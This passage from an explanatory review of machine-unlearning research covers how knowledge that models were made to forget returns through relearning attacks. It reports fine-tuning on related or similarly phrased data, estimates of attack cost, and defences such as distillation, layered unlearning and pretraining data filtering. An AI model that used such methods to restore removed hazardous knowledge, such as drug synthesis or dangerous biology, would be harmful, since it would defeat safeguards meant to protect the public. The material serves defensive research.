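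5. Do the same fine-tuning on a model trained from scratch without the 500 pictures.

The never-exposed model recognised just under half of the 500 pictures, because it had learned about aeroplanes from the rest of the category. Further training on the retain set left that figure almost unchanged. Several unlearned models also started near 50 percent, so the unlearning appeared to have worked. But after the same further training, which included none of the 500 pictures, they recognised nearly all of them. This happened with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling. SCRUB pushes a model's answers on the forget set away from its old answers, and Circuit Breakers does the same to its internal representations.

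The choice of unusual pictures matters because a never-exposed model recognises a typical aeroplane anyway, so a high score on typical pictures doesn't show whether an unlearned model has kept anything from them. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose the forget set at random, the never-exposed model got nearly all of it right, because most pictures are typical. At the clinic, any model trained on other diabetics would likewise recognise a textbook case, but it would be less likely to recognise a patient whose test results look like a different disease. If the unlearned model still diagnoses her correctly, it has probably kept something from her file. A test on a random sample of deleted patients could easily miss this.

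The contrast was even sharper with 500 unusual pictures from all ten categories. The never-exposed model's score stayed very low, even after it trained on up to 100 of the forgotten pictures, because learning one unusual picture helps little with recognizing another. Many of the unlearned models again scored close to 100 percent.

Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with new pictures of the same kinds of things, and recovery was weaker. Training on familiar data therefore seems to restore more of what the model unlearned. This is awkward for the clinic, because the safest way to keep a model useful after unlearning is to continue training it on the data it is allowed to keep.

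Membership inference, a common privacy test, did not predict relearning. A simple attack was right 52.2 percent of the time for the never-exposed model, 51.6 percent for SCRUB and 55.0 percent for Circuit Breakers. All three results are close to chance, yet the SCRUB and Circuit Breakers models later relearned almost everything. A more sophisticated attack might have done better.

The effect was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger pictures. SCRUB's score on the forgotten pictures rose from 85.7 to 93.4 percent, while the never-exposed model's fell from 67.5 to 63.5 percent. SCRUB had not unlearned these pictures very well, so it had less to recover.

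### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict a model's resistance to relearning from how far unlearning had moved its weights, measured as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the weights of the original and unlearned models. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling moved the weights only a little, and the resulting models relearned almost completely. Methods that moved the weights further generally produced more resistant models.

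They also looked at models part of the way between the two:

θ(a) = (1 − a) × θ_original + a × θ_unlearned

As a goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. Accuracy collapsed in the middle of the line from the original to the never-exposed model, so the two were quite separate solutions. It did not collapse on the line to SCRUB's model, so further training could apparently move that model back towards the original without passing through weights that perform badly.

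Distance predicted resistance to relearning better than the other measure did. One method was designed to create a region of poor performance midway between the original and unlearned weights, but it left the weights fairly close to where they started. Its models were easier to restore than models whose weights had moved further.

Moving a model's weights a long distance can't guarantee that it has forgotten what it memorised, though. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but none of the model's answers. The pattern holds for the methods in this experiment, but a developer who aimed only to maximise distance could do so without removing anything.

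### Suppression of intact knowledge

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds something that blocks it. Some methods do exactly this. *BLADE* freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter on top, about 0.2 percent of the size of a 7-billion-weight model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as a practical benefit that a developer can restore the original model by switching the adapter off.

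*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that methods that change the original weights work in much the same way, by creating a shared "inhibitor" that suppresses every fact in the forget set. On this account, training on a few of those facts removes the inhibitor, so the rest return too.

A tiny 145-weight classifier of points on a plane illustrates this. It unlearned two groups of points, A and B, and its accuracy on both fell to 2 percent or less. Retraining it on B alone raised its accuracy on A to 93 percent. In a small language model with three tokens, the same treatment raised accuracy on A from 33 to 76 percent.

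The toy results don't prove that a separate mechanism exists. In the classifier, the effect was larger when the groups overlapped and much smaller when they were far apart, so some of the recovery may be ordinary learning about neighbouring points. Qian and colleagues found better evidence when they unlearned the groups one after the other, to create a separate inhibitor for A. Retraining on B then brought accuracy on A to only 30 percent.

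### Changes that are easy to reverse

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of fast relearning in the structure of the model's representations. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant components that accounted for most of the variation, and barely changed the many minor ones.

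For each component k, they measured how much of the change later training undid:

recovery ratio = (value after unlearning − value after relearning) / (value after unlearning − original value)

A ratio of 1 means that relearning reversed the change completely. For dominant components it was often above 0.9, and for minor ones it was much lower. A simplified model of training predicts this pattern. After T steps of relearning,

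recovery ratio ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variation along the component and c is a constant. Take a dominant component with σ² = 1 and a minor one with σ² = 0.01. By the time cT reaches 3, relearning has reversed 95 percent of the first change and 3 percent of the second. It would need 100 times as many steps to reverse 95 percent of the second.

The derivation treats the network as nearly linear and assumes that the relearning data vary in the same dominant directions as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by confining unlearning to the minor components. They used Deeb and Roger's procedure on questions about cyberattacks, retraining on four-fifths of the questions and testing on the rest. "MLP breaking" makes the outputs of certain layers unlike their original outputs. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from each training update.

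| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | not tested |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The new technique made little difference by itself. CIR accounted for most of the effect, and combining the two brought the final score fairly close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 65.1 to 64.7 percent. CIR also avoids dominant components, so its success supports the explanation, but it doesn't support the idea that changing the unlearning penalty alone is enough.

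### Similar sentences

In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues found that training on a small dataset only loosely related to the unlearned material could reverse unlearning. In one case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had indicated the opposite. Its on-topic and off-topic datasets differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best recovery during training, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. In the Harry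 Potter test, even meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") worked about as well.

They then ran a cleaner comparison, in which a model learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of those authors. They tested whether, after further training, it could again give an author's full name when asked about, for example, the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One group of models trained on other questions about those ten authors. Another trained on the same kind of question as the test, "What is the full name of the author born in …?", but about authors the model had not unlearned.

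The questions in the same form restored far more names than the on-topic questions did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the on-topic questions restored none, although some of them contained names the model was supposed to have forgotten. The questions in the same form restored some names after a few updates. After unlearning with SCRUB, they restored all the forgotten names. A model that had never seen the names couldn't have learned them from those questions, so the names must still have been in the weights.

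To measure similarity, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sentence)

The questions in the same form scored 0.45 on average, and the on-topic ones 0.23. The score is a crude measure of grammar. The filler text in the Harry Potter test scores about the same as real descriptions of the characters, and Yoon and colleagues take this as the reason the filler worked equally well. But filler text doesn't share much sentence structure with an English question, so something else may explain that result.

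Sentence form can't explain the recovered aeroplanes, since pictures have no sentences, but it fits well with suppression. If unlearning trains a model to block answers to "What is the full name of …?", training it to answer that kind of question again would remove the block for every person whose name was unlearned. This shared block may be stored in the dominant components. The three explanations could describe the same weakness, but no one has tested them together on one model.

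The topic of the retraining text may matter more for facts that nobody has tried to unlearn. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, Enron addresses resurfaced mainly after training on text with overlapping names. That training only had to strengthen a weak memory, because no unlearning had blocked it.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the forget set in many forms before unlearning, so that the model can't rely on blocking one type of question. They report that this suppressed relearning, made unlearning faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

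### Training for a flat minimum

Fan and colleagues try to anticipate the attacker. Relearning shifts the weights by some amount δ, so they look for weights θ at which unlearning survives the worst small shift:

minimise over θ: [the largest forget loss at θ + δ, for any ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λ × (retain loss at θ)

Here the forget loss is low when the model has forgotten, and ρ is the size of shift the developer prepares for. The worst shift points roughly along the gradient of the forget loss, which gives the approximation

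largest forget loss ≈ forget loss + ρ × (length of its gradient)

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, so that a small change doesn't undo the unlearning. Fan and colleagues found that this and related smoothing methods consistently improved resistance to relearning on tests of dangerous knowledge and copyrighted text. The methods also helped against prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

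Flat-minimum training protects against weight shifts only up to size ρ, and an attacker who trains for longer can exceed that. Xiao and colleagues also found that it still works mainly through the dominant components, so relearning easily reverses its effect.

### Unlearning in layers

Layered unlearning is Qian and colleagues' attempt to give a model several inhibitors instead of one. The clinic would divide its 1,000 documents into three groups and proceed in stages:

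1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Unlearn all three.

Training on C should then remove the last stage's inhibitor but leave the earlier ones in place. Qian and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-weight model with WMDP, a set of four-option questions about dangerous knowledge. They retrained the model either on questions or on raw text about the same subjects.

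| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

The barrier works in only one direction. Someone with documents from C recovered almost nothing about A by retraining on questions, but someone with documents from A recovered as much about C as before, or slightly more. The clinic would therefore have to guess which documents an outsider is least likely to have, and unlearn those first. Retraining on raw text weakened the barrier even in the direction where it worked. A layered version of an NPO-like method gave weaker protection, but it worked partly in both directions.

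The method also takes a lot of compute and needs careful tuning at every stage. With k groups, the model has to distinguish all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Qian and colleagues didn't test later training on unrelated data, which the clinic does every month.

### Moving the weights further

Siddiqui and colleagues used their finding about distance to design defences. The simplest, weight distortion, adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Certified unlearning also uses noise and fine-tuning, but weight distortion has no clipping or proof, so it guarantees no ε.

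The table shows how many of the forgotten aeroplanes each model recognised before and after further training on the retain set. It compares weight distortion with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set with a mild pull of all weights towards zero.

| Epochs of unlearning | Pull towards zero: before | Pull towards zero: after | Weight distortion: before | Weight distortion: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
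| 1 | 100% | 100% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Weight distortion was effective after one epoch. Unlearning for 100 epochs took about 2.5 hours, nearly as long as the original 3 hours of training, so if the clinic needed that many epochs it might as well retrain from scratch. The remaining rise to about 60 percent may not all be recovered memory, because the distorted models also got three to six percentage points better at recognising new pictures during the same training, as they recovered from the noise.

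The distorted models didn't recover completely. After further training, they recognised about 90 percent of new pictures, compared with 93 to 94 percent for the other method. Across all the methods, the most resistant models tended to be the least accurate.

Another defence directly rewards distance from the original weights. It did well on ResNet-18, but when Siddiqui and colleagues used the same settings on a network with about twice as many weights, it became vulnerable. A developer would probably have to retune it for each model, which requires a never-exposed model or some other reliable test of success. An older defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated relearning and had worked on language models. It took about nine hours and added no resistance in the aeroplane test.

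### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a single number for how slowly a model relearns. Let E(t) be the model's error on the forget set after t steps of training on that set, and let E* be the lowest error it can reach. The relearning convergence delay is

delay = ∫₀^∞ (E(t) − E*) dt

This is the area between the falling error curve and its final level. In practice, Tran and Woo add up the excess error over a limited number of steps.

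Suppose a model's excess error starts at 2 and falls in a straight line to zero over 100 steps. Its delay score is 100. If the fall takes 400 steps, the score is 400. But a model whose excess error starts at 8 and falls to zero in 100 steps also scores 400, although an attacker could restore it as quickly as the first model. A developer can therefore raise the score by making the model's answers worse, without removing anything.

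Tran and Woo prove a bound for gradient descent:

0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) × (E(0) − E*)

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the error at the unlearned weights. When their ratio is large, the error surface resembles a long, narrow valley, and gradient descent moves slowly along it. The proof assumes that the error is convex, which is not true of deep networks, and that training always reaches the best possible weights. The supporting analysis also assumes that the curvature ratio shrinks during training. Even for a model that meets these assumptions, the theorem gives a maximum delay. A defender needs a minimum delay, and the only minimum the theorem gives is zero.

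Their unlearning method is designed to raise both factors in the bound. It uses gradient ascent to increase the starting error, and at each step mixes a little of a freshly randomised network into the weights to increase the curvature ratio. In image classifiers, the versions with random mixing had long delays and stayed close to a retrained model. When 30 percent of the data had to be unlearned, their accuracy and privacy scores differed from the retrained model's by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.0 for plain fine-tuning. Another method, SALUN, also had long delays, but it classified only 57 percent of the retain set correctly, compared with 93 percent for the retrained model.

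The ranking reversed in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Tran and Woo trained to unlearn nudity. Stable Diffusion needs a different training algorithm, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Adding both parts of the new method to an existing one shortened the delay from 538 to 517, and adding them to SALUN shortened it from 530 to 507. These reductions are only about 4 percent, but the method was meant to lengthen the delay.

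A privacy budget limits what anyone can learn by any method, and the losses from separate releases add up to a valid total. The delay resembles a budget within one training run, where it runs down step by step, but it describes only one model, one dataset and one training algorithm, and delays from different kinds of training can't be added. It is also measured for an attacker who already has the whole forget set. Someone who has Ruth's file can find out that she has diabetes without retraining a model, and a long delay on that test doesn't limit what the clinic's next update might bring back for someone who has never seen the file.

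## How much training it takes to restore removed knowledge

Researchers measure how long removal lasts by how much training brings the knowledge back. Months are a poor unit because a clinic that trains on ten new patients a month changes its model far less than one that trains on ten thousand. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an early measure called relearn time, the number of passes through the forget set before an unlearned model regains the original model's accuracy on it. In a later version, the Anamnesis Index, the count ends once accuracy is within a chosen margin of the original model's, because waiting for an exact match can be misleading.

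More recent experiments count steps, tokens or computing power, which are related as follows:

tokens = steps × passages per step × tokens per passage

arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × tokens

The second line is a common rule of thumb for language models. A run of 10,000 steps with 16 passages of 2,048 tokens each uses up to 328 million tokens. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly ten hours on one high-end chip. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of the amount of training, because recent experiments have used from about 33,000 to 262,000 tokens per step.

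### The cost of teaching a never-exposed model

Even a never-exposed model can learn a subject if someone trains it on the forget set, so a fair measure of resistance is a ratio:

relative cost = training that restores the knowledge / training that teaches it to a never-exposed model

The unlearned model and the never-exposed model have to reach the same score with the same kind of training. If the clinic's unlearned model needs 2 million tokens before it can explain again how to make the illegal drug, and a never-exposed model needs 20 million, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.1. A ratio below 1 means the unlearned model has a head start, and a ratio above 1 means something is making the subject harder for it to learn.

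Models can have a head start on relearning single facts, as the speech models did on German. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared facts that a model had learned and lost with facts it had never been given. Both sets used the same names, possible answers and sentence patterns, and the model got the same amount of training on each. It learned the lost facts faster in every repeat of the experiment. The average advantage was 0.177 nats of loss, which corresponds to making the right answer about 1.2 times as probable.

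Whether an unlearned model recovers more than a retrained one can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) gave the same 50 updates to a retrained model and to image generators that had unlearned one category. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on pictures of faces. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for models of factual databases. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tested a language model that had unlearned with a version of NPO that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. The model came close to matching a never-exposed one throughout relearning, but the attack used only a tenth of the forget set.

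A model can need many training steps to recover knowledge it still contains. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned the rules of an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. The longer that second training lasted, the more steps the network needed to relearn the deleted rules. But the number of steps began to rise while a probe of the network's inner workings could still detect the relevant information almost perfectly, so the extra steps at that stage were undoing the suppression of knowledge the network still had.

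### Copying a never-exposed model's behaviour

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model would resist relearning if it behaved exactly like a never-exposed one. They trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half in English and half in Korean, and a never-exposed model on the English half only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the never-exposed model's probabilities for the next token, in both languages. They measured the remaining difference as

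Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible token. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and training brought it close to zero.

Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the fastest recovery. The copy relearned Korean much faster than the model it had copied, although the two had behaved almost identically beforehand. The same happened with arithmetic, where the never-exposed model had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

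A third model, which started from random weights, was also trained to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the never-exposed model. Since both copies had the same teacher, the first copy's head start must have come from its old weights. The clinic could not tell which kind of copy it had by testing only the model's answers.

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The clinic has no never-exposed model to use as the teacher, but it could use its unlearned model. That model's answers contain little information about the drug, so a new student model would learn little about it from them, even if the knowledge remains in the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues tried this after three unlearning methods, including RMU. The removed knowledge was much harder to restore in the students than in their teachers, and in some cases nearly as hard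 as in a model trained on filtered data.

Distillation produces a worse student when the teacher model is worse. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU got 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 80 percent for the best method. It also still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3 percent. Distillation helped after RMU too, but the student resisted relearning less than the one distilled after the best method.

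### Adding noise before distillation

Training a fresh student costs about as much as retraining from scratch. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The clinic would do the following:

1. Unlearn the subject with an existing method.
2. Make a copy of the unlearned model and damage its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs, until it regains at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the knowledge to be kept.

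The second step uses the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here N is a set of random weights like those at the start of training, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α = β = 1 it is a completely new network. The choice of α mattered much more than the choice of β. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but slowing the relearning of arithmetic took at least 0.55.

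At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining took. The clinic would therefore save at most 40 percent of the computation. It might save more on labelling, because the method needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

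The results were weaker on an existing language model with 2 billion weights. With α = 0.25 and no noise, the method made dangerous knowledge harder to restore under all seven kinds of attack, but the model scored about 5 percent lower on a general-knowledge test. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too briefly, using only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

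### Filtering documents before training

A developer can also leave the subject out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to a hazardous area of biology, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a long list, about 8 percent of the total. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered text.

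O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as methods applied after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on the same amount of Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly restored the knowledge in models protected by Circuit Breakers.

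A filtered model has not seen the removed subject, except in documents that the filter missed. Restoring the knowledge therefore takes roughly as much training as teaching the subject from scratch, which is quite little. The 300 million tokens amount to about 1/1,800 of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single such run would cost about $50 if the attacker already has the data and the skill.

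O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Data for the clinic's illegal drug would be easier to get if the instructions are already in public textbooks.

The choice of test also affects how much training it appears to take to restore removed knowledge. On the original multiple-choice questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. One attack that altered the model's internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but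 failed on this version, so it may have improved the model's guessing without restoring any knowledge.

### Filtering individual tokens

Filtering whole documents removes a lot of harmless text and still misses short passages on the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology intact. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 percent of all documents contained at least one medical token.

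The researchers tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. They used each method to train models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When asked how adults get botulism, a type of food poisoning, the largest model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

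The effect of filtering grew with model size. With token removal, the 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford measured how much training it takes to restore medical knowledge by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU. Loss masking required 3 times as many tokens as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of document filtering over unlearning was much smaller in this study than in *Deep Ignorance*, which used different data and a different test.

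Before fine-tuning, the RMU model seemed to retain the least medical knowledge. Its loss on medical text was three times that of the token-removal model, but this loss fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning.

With every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover the removed knowledge. The share fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method, so the advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size. But Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend for filtering in protein models. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that left out one class of proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing data.

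| Weights | Operations needed for full recovery, in units of 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|
| 35 million | less than 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

Even the largest model cost less than $80 to restore, but larger models needed a bigger share of their original training tokens. The two studies may disagree partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. If a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text and needs five times as many tokens to recover, the share halves even though the attacker has to do more work.

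Timing matters too. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40 percent of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, also using medicine as the test subject. They first removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the text. After every 50 steps of training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which added about 2 percent to the computation. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

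| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the training needed to restore the removed knowledge by about 3 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. The model sizes aren't perfectly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and stronger token filtering at the largest size to limit the damage to general performance.

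A relative training requirement of 20 means that the model needed more training to relearn the subject than a model that had never been taught it would need to learn it. A certificate with a small ε rules this out, so a developer who wants relearning to take as much training as possible may have to give up such a certificate.

The technique depends on how the optimiser handles its running averages of past gradients, which it uses to choose each update. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When both used the same averages, suppression looked much stronger at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

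Every model recovered within the tested budget, and two million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or perhaps 15 novels. Document filtering alone resisted relearning for only about one novel's worth of text, compared with 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. However, *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* measured recovery very differently. A model might learn to predict medical papers fairly well by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer factual questions. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had also trained on about 27 times as much text as the largest model in *DETER*, so there was more to catch up on.

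### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it hasn't stored. If a user pastes a textbook chapter about the drug into the clinic's model, or the model finds the chapter with a search tool, it may be able to explain the method without any further training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. Adding Circuit Breakers largely prevented them from using it. But when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary, none of the defences worked, alone or in combination.

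They point out that someone with a search tool could also read the results without the model, which may limit the harm. This is less reassuring if the model can explain or apply a passage that the reader wouldn't understand. Developers who keep their weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied facts, because they could offer everyone the same model but give only trusted users access to a database on the sensitive subject.

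### New data that bring the subject back

If the clinic filters its original training text but not the documents it adds every month, its model can still learn about the drug from those documents. Filters also make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

Related data that the filter allows may also help a model recover. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for permitted proteins only. On one test involving the withheld class, this closed 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. The clinic therefore shouldn't assume that new chemistry textbooks will have as little effect as the Wikipedia text in *Deep Ignorance*.

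It's also unclear how these results apply to the largest models. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion weights, and most experiments used far smaller ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering might eventually shrink again, because a very capable model could learn a subject from the few passages that slip through or from examples in the prompt. The trends also rest on few training runs. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and Glarou and Jaggi repeated the fine-tuning but not the original training.

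### Why relearning costs don't add up like privacy losses

Suppose a test shows that training on 2 million tokens about the drug restores the clinic's removed knowledge, and the filter misses 200,000 such tokens every month. Dividing 2 million by 200,000 gives an estimate of ten months before the knowledge returns. This resembles the calculation with Ruth's privacy budget, but it is less reliable even as a minimum.

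The lowest possible cost of restoring the knowledge is

C_min = min over all attacks a of C(a)

Any successful test shows how much training one attack needed, so C_min is at most 2 million tokens and could be much lower. An ε, by contrast, limits every possible attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can't establish the worst case. Lee and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi tried several learning rates to find the fastest recovery, but someone could still find a better attack.

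The ten-month estimate could also be too short. The test used concentrated text on the subject and a learning rate chosen for fast recovery, whereas the clinic's 200,000 tokens would be scattered among patient files. The model also wouldn't necessarily recover by a tenth each month. After RMU, much of the removed knowledge returns in the first few training steps, so most of the recovery might happen in the first month.

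Undoing two defences together may take less training than the sum of what each takes alone. If it takes 2 million tokens to undo one defence and 1 million to undo another, the same 2 million tokens might undo both. When O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with Circuit Breakers, the models' resistance to fine-tuning improved only slightly, if at all, although they resisted some other attacks better.
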